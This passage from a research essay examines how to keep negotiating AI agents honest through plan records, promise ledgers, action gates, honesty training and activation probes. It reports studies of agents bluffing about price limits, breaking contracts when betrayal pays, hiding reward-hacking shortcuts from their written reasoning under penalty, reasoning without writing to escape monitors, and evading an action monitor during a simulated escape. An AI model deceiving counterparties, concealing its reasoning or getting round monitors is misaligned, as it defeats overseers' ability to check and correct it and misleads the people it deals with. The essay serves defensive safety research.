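*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) comes closest to the full design. Its agent negotiates tariffs and trade shares for simulated countries. A planner writes a structured intent with a product, a main demand, a limit on concessions and a fallback. The dialogue has to follow this intent, and a program checks each formal proposal against it before signing.

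The agent reached agreement in 85% of cases, compared with 75% for a prompted negotiator, and its countries ended with an economic score of 68.8 instead of 57.1. Adding the planner to an agent that already had a memory and a model of its opponents raised the score from 59.0 to 63.9. So the separation is compatible with good results, and planning seems to contribute to them. But Kong and colleagues did not test the checker alone or measure whether the messages were true. The checker examines formal proposals, so an agent could probably make a valid offer of 90 while falsely saying "90 is my maximum".

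### What a refusal reveals

An agent that can't lie about its limit can refuse to discuss it, but the refusal may still reveal something about it. Suppose the supplier thinks the limit is equally likely to be 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120, an average of 100. The agent benefits from revealing a low limit because doing so persuades the supplier to ask for less. If the agent states its limit when it is 80 or 90 and refuses otherwise, the supplier can infer from a refusal that the limit is at least 100, with an average of 110.

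An agent with a limit of 100 now does better by stating it, since refusing makes its limit look like 110. Then a refusal implies a limit of 110 or 120, so an agent with a limit of 110 also does better by stating it. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only an agent with the highest limit stays silent, and its silence reveals its limit.

The purchasing agent can avoid revealing its limit through a refusal by giving the same refusal whatever the limit is. The reader that checks outgoing messages would then have to block "90 is my maximum" even when it was true, so the agent would lose a useful honest statement. This works best if the writer doesn't know the limit, because the wording of the refusal then can't vary with it. Suppliers also have to know that the refusal is routine.

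Refusing to answer one question probably prevents few deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested a much more drastic restriction in supply-chain bargaining, where agents could exchange only numerical offers and no messages. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible joint gains that the agents achieved fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. These agents already had a structured contract to bargain over, so the losses could be larger where the two sides need to talk to discover what to trade.

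### Keeping promises after the plan changes

The record describes the present plan, so it can't protect a promise once the plan changes. The ledger does this by storing the promise separately. Tang and colleagues use a definition from research on software agents that would work well as a ledger entry. A commitment is

$$c = \langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle,$$

where $x$ owes $y$ the action $\alpha$ once the condition $\varphi$ holds, within the period $\delta$, unless $\rho$ releases it.

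Suppose the purchasing agent promises on Monday to order 500 valves at 95 if the supplier confirms by Friday that it can deliver by 1 June. The company is $x$, the supplier is $y$, the confirmation is $\varphi$ and the order is $\alpha$. The period $\delta$ extends far enough past Friday's deadline for the company to place the order. The supplier can release the company from the promise at any time, and this release is $\rho$.

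On Wednesday another supplier offers the same valves at 88. Cicero would have replanned and could have broken its promise to the first supplier for a modest gain. The gate checks the new order against the ledger and blocks it because the company can't afford both orders. The block lasts until the first supplier releases the company or misses Friday's deadline. If the agent had written only "I expect to order from you", the gate could allow the switch once the agent had told the first supplier.

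A supplier could exploit a binding promise by stalling while prices move in its favour. The planner should therefore approve each promise before the writer offers it, and every promise should have an expiry date. The agent can also make fewer promises.

The gate has to check an agent's actions because an agent may break rules it has promised to follow. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models strongly committed in every run to following their rules, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. A gate that checked only these commitments would have missed the violations.

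Reminding a model how others have behaved is also less effective than blocking its actions. Bhandary and colleagues also gave agents a memory of their neighbours' behaviour in the resource game described earlier, where 44% of declarations were false even without permission to lie. The memory reduced direct betrayals but left the overall rate of deception about the same.

Open-ended actions are the gate's main weakness. In Diplomacy, a program can compare a promise with every legal order, but a purchasing agent with email and a browser could get around the gate by asking a colleague to place the competing order, or by buying a slightly different valve under another part number. The gate is much more reliable at the few steps that transfer money or legal obligations, such as payment and signature, than elsewhere.

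Vague promises are hard to enforce for a similar reason. "We'll look after you next year" names no action, so the gate can't determine which actions would break it. The reader could send such a sentence back until the writer states who will do what by when, or drops it. This would make the agent sound stiffer than a human buyer, but it would also reduce misunderstandings between models. Shi and colleagues found that some models treat an announcement as binding and others as non-binding, and that the resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Attaching the ledger entry to the message would give both sides the same terms.

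### Diplomacy agents that signed contracts

Researchers at DeepMind have tested something very close to the gate. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, built agents that exchange formal contracts instead of sentences. A contract limits what each side may do on the next turn. Let $R$ be the set of actions it allows, and $\pi(a)$ the probability that the agent would otherwise choose action $a$. Under the contract, the probability becomes

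$$\pi^{R}(a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{a' \in R} \pi(a')} & \text{if } a \in R \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent therefore never chooses a forbidden action, however profitable it is, whereas a large enough gain could always outweigh Cicero's rule.

In games against agents that couldn't communicate, agents that made binding agreements on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often. A simpler contract, in which two players agreed not to attack each other, raised wins by up to 56%.

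The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated type assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and chose its best move in response. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word. An honest purchasing agent could be at the same disadvantage against suppliers that have no gate of their own.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents stopped making agreements with anyone who had broken one. Others also punished the offender for the rest of the game, choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the offender's. When most players punished offenders, agents no longer gained by breaking agreements.

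Finally, they tuned a contract-breaker to play against six punishers. It learned to break contracts only when the gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the punishers did. With the non-aggression contract, its first betrayal came on average around turn 82, in games that lasted about 101 turns.

A buyer could do something similar by recording suppliers' promises in its ledger alongside its own, and giving less business to suppliers that break them. The protection would be weakest near the end of a relationship, when the supplier has little future business to lose. Punishment also disadvantages the punisher, and Kramár and colleagues found that agents have some incentive to stop punishing.

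It helped their agents greatly that everyone could see when a player broke a contract, but the supplier may never find out that the company would have paid 100. Sanctions can therefore deter broken promises much better than they deter lies about private facts.

### What honesty costs the negotiator

The cost depends on how many suppliers would have believed the lie. Suppose 60% of suppliers would accept 85 and the other 40% need at least 95. The purchasing agent can handle its offer of 90 in three ways:

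- It falsely calls 90 its final offer. If suppliers believe this, the cheaper ones accept and the company gains 10 a valve. The others refuse, and the agent raises its offer to 97 and gains 3. The average gain is 7.2.
- It makes 90 its final offer and puts this on the ledger, so the gate blocks anything higher. It gains 10 from the cheaper suppliers and loses the others. The average is 6.
- It makes no claim. The cheaper suppliers hold out for 95 and the others for 97, and the average gain is 4.2.

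These numbers are invented, but they show that an honest agent can still be firm. "90 is my final offer" becomes true when the agent can no longer go higher. The bluff still earns 1.2 more than the binding offer, because the agent can fall back on the expensive suppliers. But if suppliers who see through the bluff hold out, as in the third case, it does better than the binding offer only while more than 60% of suppliers believe it. The binding offer also depends on suppliers believing it, so the company would have to convince them that the gate exists.

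Experiments suggest that language models can gain by hiding the truth. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), sellers who knew about a transmission fault that would lower the price consistently got more when no deception detector was monitoring them. However, comparing monitored and unmonitored sellers can't separate the value of the lies from other effects of monitoring.

More lying doesn't always bring more success. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that bidding agents deceived by default, and that explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's messages more densely deceptive without improving its win rate. The same was true of the untrained bargainers in the haggling tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. One of them, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller, claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one.

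Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer for profit, and its price advantage depended almost entirely on its messages. When they removed the messages, the advantage fell from about 22% of the available gains to 1%. An agent that has learned to profit through its messages would probably lose more from a truthfulness check than one that exaggerates out of habit.

The gate can also save its owner money. One of their trained sellers pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer. A purchasing agent with a gate at 100 could not have accepted such a deal, even if the seller had persuaded it to agree.

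### Operators who want to bluff

A company that profits from bluffing can defeat the design by changing the record. For example, it could enter 90 as its limit, have the agent truthfully report that figure, and raise the limit to 100 after the supplier refuses. The supplier is deceived even though every part works as intended. Cicero had the same weakness, because its program could have given the dialogue model a false intent.

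The auction rules that Albayaydh and Zhao wrote for their agents offer a partial remedy. Each bidder first submits a hash of its bid, a code computed from the bid that doesn't reveal the amount. When the bidder later discloses the bid, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A purchasing agent could similarly give a marketplace a hash of its limit before negotiating, and an auditor could later confirm that the limit was 100 from the start. This would expose a limit that changed during the negotiation, but not a company that had always planned to set the limit too low and reopen the talks.

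Another approach is to change the rules so that lying brings no advantage. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Albayaydh and Zhao tested this with two fairly small models. One bid its exact value in all 30 trials and the other in only one trial, although the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. Good incentives evidently don't guarantee that a model will report its value accurately.

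A company acting alone has little reason to accept these controls unless it deals with the same suppliers repeatedly and wants them to trust it. A marketplace could require the controls for everyone, which would also protect honest agents from the disadvantage that Kramár and colleagues found.

### Training the model itself to be honest

The main alternative is to train the model not to mislead, so that fewer drafts need correcting. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control*, did this with a model that sold fruit. Only the seller knew the quality of each fruit. During training, the seller lost points whenever a detector found a false claim that one kind of fruit was the best or worst.

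The researchers tested the seller in 423 conversations at each of ten stages of training. Without the penalty, the detector found false claims in 6 to 41 conversations per stage. With the penalty, it found them in 0 or 1, compared with 18 for human sellers. But the researchers used the same detector for training and testing, and it recognised only a few sentence patterns, so in both it would have missed a seller that praised bad apples using different phrasing.

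*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to estimate what the listener believes after each message, then scores how far those beliefs are from the truth. This can catch misleading hints and omissions that a list of claims would miss. Training on whole conversations reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models, which is the strongest result for honesty training.

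This measure would need changes before it suited the purchasing agent. A supplier that doesn't know the agent's limit will usually have a wrong belief about it, and the agent could correct that belief only by revealing the limit, so training on this measure might teach the agent to reveal confidential facts. Leaving those facts out of the score would avoid the problem, but training would no longer discourage false claims such as "90 is my maximum". A better version might penalise the agent only for making the supplier's belief less accurate than a plain refusal would.

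Other results are weaker. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), honesty training lowered one model's rate of deception from 21% to 17% or 18%, but the uncertainty range included no improvement. Training the same model to favour the business raised the rate to between 23% and 25%.

Better models may also need less correction. In the test of impossible promises, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies with no tools and no guard, about a tenth of the smaller models' rate. Tang and colleagues caution that the same model was also the judge, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

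Combining training with checking makes sense because they fail in different cases. Training can reduce flattery, invented reasons and misleading hints, which the record doesn't cover. But it can't show a supplier that a particular message is true, and an honest model may still forget a promise or change its plan. The record and the ledger cover limits, quotes and promises, and they leave evidence that an auditor can inspect.

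Developers could also train the writer on pairs of records and truthful messages, as Meta's researchers did with orders, so that the reader has less to block. They should avoid using the reader to reward the writer during training, because the writer could learn which phrases the reader fails to flag. It might then rephrase "90 is my maximum" as something like "90 is where this has to end for us".

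## Whether a language model's written plan is the one it acts on

Cicero's planned orders for the current turn were the orders it would submit if nobody wrote another message. Checking a message against those orders therefore meant checking it against the action itself, without having to establish separately whether Cicero intended to follow its plan.

A general-purpose agent normally has no such list. Its plan is text, and the model that wrote it chooses actions later, in a separate step. Suppose the purchasing agent records that it will wait until Friday for the valve supplier's answer before asking anyone else for a quote, and tells the supplier so. The reader finds that the message matches the record and lets it through, but on Wednesday the agent asks three other firms for quotes. A gate that enforces promises might block those requests, but comparing the message with the record doesn't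 protect anyone here, because the record didn't describe what the agent would do.

A language model's written plan can differ from the one it acts on because the model ignores the written plan, wrote it to justify a decision it had already reached, or learned in training what a plan should look like.

### Plans the agent doesn't follow

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task. The plan stayed in the prompt while the model chose its actions one at a time. A program then checked whether the actions completed every step of the plan in the declared order, ignoring any extra actions in between. The ranges below cover the three models.

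| Tasks | Runs that followed the whole plan | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
| Tasks on simulated websites (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

Long plans fail more often partly because they have more steps. With DeepSeek-V4 on Mind2Web, 39% of plans with four or five steps survived. If every step is independent and equally likely to survive, that implies about an 81% chance per step, and a nine-step plan should survive about 15% of the time. The measured figure for eight to ten steps was 10%. A model that deviates from its plan at roughly one step in five could therefore produce a result close to this without abandoning its plans wholesale.

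The test is strict, and many of the departures were probably sensible. An agent that plans to look for an apple in the fridge has no reason to open the fridge after finding one on the table. But a departure that helps with the task can still make an earlier message false, as with the three extra quotes.

Agents sometimes seem to depart from a plan because they forget it. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models and eight variations of its plan. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved the results. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training that were often incomplete.

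Reminders won't help an agent that has the right information but acts against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes agents navigating simple text maps. The researchers estimated separately what each agent believed about the map and which actions it valued. They concluded that some failures came from how the agent turned information into action rather than missing information.

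### Plans that justify a decision already made

The purchasing agent might choose a supplier because the company's instructions mention that supplier first, but record fast delivery as the reason. If it then tells the losing supplier that it chose based on delivery speed, the message will match the record but still be false.

Something similar happens in a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In one common experiment, researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt. According to a summary in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models frequently base their answer on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. They also often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

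Researchers can test whether the text affects the outcome by tampering with it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four standard ways:

- asking for the answer without any reasoning
- inserting mistakes into the reasoning
- paraphrasing it
- replacing it with meaningless filler

If the answer stays the same after someone has put a serious mistake into the reasoning, the model probably wasn't relying on it.

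*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states the idea more generally. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the written reasoning and $A$ the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that matters takes the route

$$P \to C \to A,$$

but a model can also take a shortcut, $P \to A$. The paper asks whether the reasoning determines the answer (sufficiency), whether it contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer (completeness), and whether changing it changes the answer (necessity). Necessity is the most useful of these for detecting a justification written afterwards. A neat argument for fast delivery may fit the choice of supplier perfectly even though the model made the choice directly from the prompt.

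A developer could run the same test on the purchasing agent by changing "offer 90" to "offer 85" in the record just before the agent acts. If the agent still offers 90, the offer didn't come from the record. Stated reasons need a different test, and *Position* (2026) describes one that changes whatever the model named as decisive. If the agent's stated reason for its choice is delivery, the developer can swap the delivery dates and see whether the choice changes.

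Written reasoning sometimes drives behaviour. In the map experiments, the researchers inserted the beginning of an agent's reasoning from one decision into another, then forced the agent to choose. The action followed the inserted text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task.

Models need to write out their reasoning less than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier managed problems that would take about 6. The institute's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes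 that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) forecasts that the trend will continue, because models that predict text better also reason better without writing.

Choosing between an offer of 90 and one of 95 is much easier than solving a 40-minute maths problem. A current model could therefore choose its offer before writing any of the plan, though the maths results don't show that models do this in negotiations.

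How much this matters depends on what is being checked. If the agent had already settled on 90 when it recorded "offer 90", a reader can still check the offer against that record. The recorded reasons are much less trustworthy, and so is any message that repeats them.

The same distinction applies to the experiments in which agents wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. Shi and colleagues call their measure "self-reported" premeditation because the private plan is also generated text and may not reflect the model's actual computation. When an agent wrote that it would announce one dish and order another, and then did so, the plan at least predicted its actions correctly. In the game about sacrifice, GPT-5.2 announced the action it had planned but then did something else in 27.9% of cases, so in those cases the plan predicted the wrong action.

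### Plans written under pressure

Penalising an agent for what it writes in its plans may teach it to write better-looking plans without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a clear example from one of Google's training runs. A penalty for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

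Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often terms related to hacking appeared in its reasoning. Yet features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

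If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, it left about 11 of them out of its reasoning. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end, and the model left out about 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the 26% measures features of the solutions, not the number of shortcuts. But anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought training was going well.

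Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other training. The explanation is still fairly secure, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning.

The same could happen to the purchasing agent's plan record. Suppose its developers search the records for plans such as "claim that 90 is the maximum" and penalise the agent for each one. The agent might stop lying, or it might keep lying without writing the lie in its plan. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, an agent that had learned to leave lies out of its plans would plan and announce the cheap dish, then order the expensive one. Its broken announcement would count as impulsive instead of premeditated, and the agent would seem to change its mind often.

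It is therefore safer to leave dishonest plans unpunished in training and block the dishonest messages when the agent tries to send them. Dishonesty first appears in the plan, so the plan can serve as a warning, but only if the agent has no incentive to make it look honest.

Training an agent to follow its recorded plan is less risky, because the penalty depends on the mismatch between plan and action, not on how the plan looks. Hirzel and Jabbarvand call for training models to follow the plans they receive, and *Position* proposes training models for self-consistency more broadly. But an agent can also avoid mismatches by writing vague plans. "Get a good price" is compatible with almost any purchase, so the record would need fixed fields for the price, the quantity and the supplier.

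Developers may also make the problem worse without penalising any plans. OpenAI's researchers found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, the UK institute found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. That limit offers little protection here, because a plan record may be only a few lines long. The institute tested models under explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

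### Letting software carry out the plan

Cicero had a link between plan and action, and developers can restore it for a language model by having a program carry out the recorded plan. If the record contains "order 500 valves at 95", the program places that order, and the model has no other way to buy anything.

The agent then can't ignore its plan, at least for actions that go through the program. It also can't hide a purchase by leaving it out of the record, because the program makes only the purchases recorded there. So pressure on the record can no longer make what the agent writes differ from what it buys. The reasons in the record can still be false, whether the model made them up afterwards or learned to write them in training, because the program never uses them. The agent can also record one plan on Monday and replace it on Wednesday, as Cicero could, so a ledger is still needed to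 keep track of promises.

Oota and colleagues tested a version of this in which the model chose one of four kinds of planning and a program then ran the task that way. Compared with leaving the plan in the prompt, this raised success from 48% to 92% on the household chores and from 36% to 44% on software repair. Some of the gain on the chores may come from extra attempts, because the kind of planning that did best there tries several complete plans and keeps the most promising result. A negotiator can't do that once the supplier has read its messages.

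These programs enforced the order of the steps, but the model still chose the actions within each step. A step like "negotiate a discount" leaves nearly every choice to the model, while "pay 95 per valve" leaves almost none. A negotiating agent's records would therefore need to list specific actions, which is much easier for payments and offers than for conversation. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes the same limit in research that translates a model's reasoning into symbols. The translation avoids the question of faithfulness in structured tasks but doesn't extend to open-ended ones.

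Holding an agent to its written plan makes it less flexible. Suppose the supplier replies that it will accept 90 if the company takes 600 valves instead of 500. The strictest of the four programs completes its plan without revising it, so it would have no way to respond to this offer. Another program revises its remaining steps after each result, which suits a negotiation much better, but each revision can make an earlier message false.

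A bad plan also does more harm when the agent has to follow it. Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that programming agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, even though they were free to depart from it. The models that Oota and colleagues tested were also unreliable at choosing how to plan. For every combination of model and benchmark, they did worse when they chose for themselves than when they always used the single best kind of planning. A sensible compromise would be to bind the agent to its plan only when it commits money or makes a promise, and to let it improvise the rest.

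### Comparing plans with actions over many episodes

Where direct execution isn't practical, developers can log every plan and every action and count how often they match. This avoids having to judge whether a particular plan was sincere, which people do badly. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Houser in which observers could distinguish promises from empty talk, but overestimated how often people kept their promises and couldn't reliably tell which ones they would keep.

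It would be unreasonable to expect a language model's actions to match its written plan perfectly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.47 between people's stated intentions and their later behaviour, so intentions account for only about a fifth of the variation in what people do.

A model's answer about how reliable it is is weak evidence about that particular model, though asking is quicker than keeping a log. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. A model's own answers predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, while the average of other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. Averaging removes some noise, which may explain part of the gap. But a model's answers about capable AI agents in general did at least as well (0.28) as its answers about itself. More capable models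 were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

Ruling out rare failures takes many logged episodes. If an agent follows its recorded plan in all of $n$ independent deals, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. After 60 deals without a failure, the agent might still break as many as one plan in 20, and lowering that bound to one in 100 would take 300 such deals.

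The rate at which a model breaks its announcements can also change with the situation. When Claude Opus 4.6 played the diner's dilemma against copies of itself, it broke all its announcements in the first round, only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In the game about sacrifice, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth. A good record on small valve orders is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep a contract worth a hundred times as much. The Diplomacy agent that learned to break contracts only when betrayal gained it a lot still kept more than 99% of them, so it would have looked almost perfect by a simple count.

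Monitoring only actions also misses some misbehaviour. In one of the UK institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of the runs. Checking purchases against a recorded plan should be easier than recognising suspicious actions in general, because the record defines what counts as a departure, but the check still depends on the log containing everything the agent did.

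### Reading the model's internal activity

Developers with access to a model's internals can also look for signs of an unwritten plan in its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a particular pattern in them.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect the hacking as it happens. Goodfire sells tools of this kind, so it has an interest in the result. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring. The higher layers are, in order, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and people.

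A probe can find only what its developers trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards reconstructions that are close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its written output didn't mention this.

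That is close to what a check on plan records would need, since it exposed a difference between what a model represented internally and what it wrote. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and only indirectly encourages true descriptions, so a description could read well and still get an important detail wrong, such as whether the agent expects to pay 90 or 100. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods.

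Anthropic has given work of this kind higher priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey writes that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

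Applying them to negotiation would take new work. A probe for insincere plans needs examples to learn from, and the obvious source is the log of plans that an agent later broke. Many of those plans were probably sincere when the agent wrote them, so a probe trained on the whole log might learn to recognise plans that are likely to change. That would be useful for warning the supplier but wouldn't detect lies. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* adds another reason for caution, because editing the agents' internal activity while they reasoned gave the researchers only limited control over what the agents did, whereas inserting different reasoning text changed their actions. The researchers may, however, have edited the wrong activity.

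A more ordinary obstacle is getting access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see them, and the supplier it is negotiating with certainly can't. Both would have to trust the model's developer to run the check and report the result.
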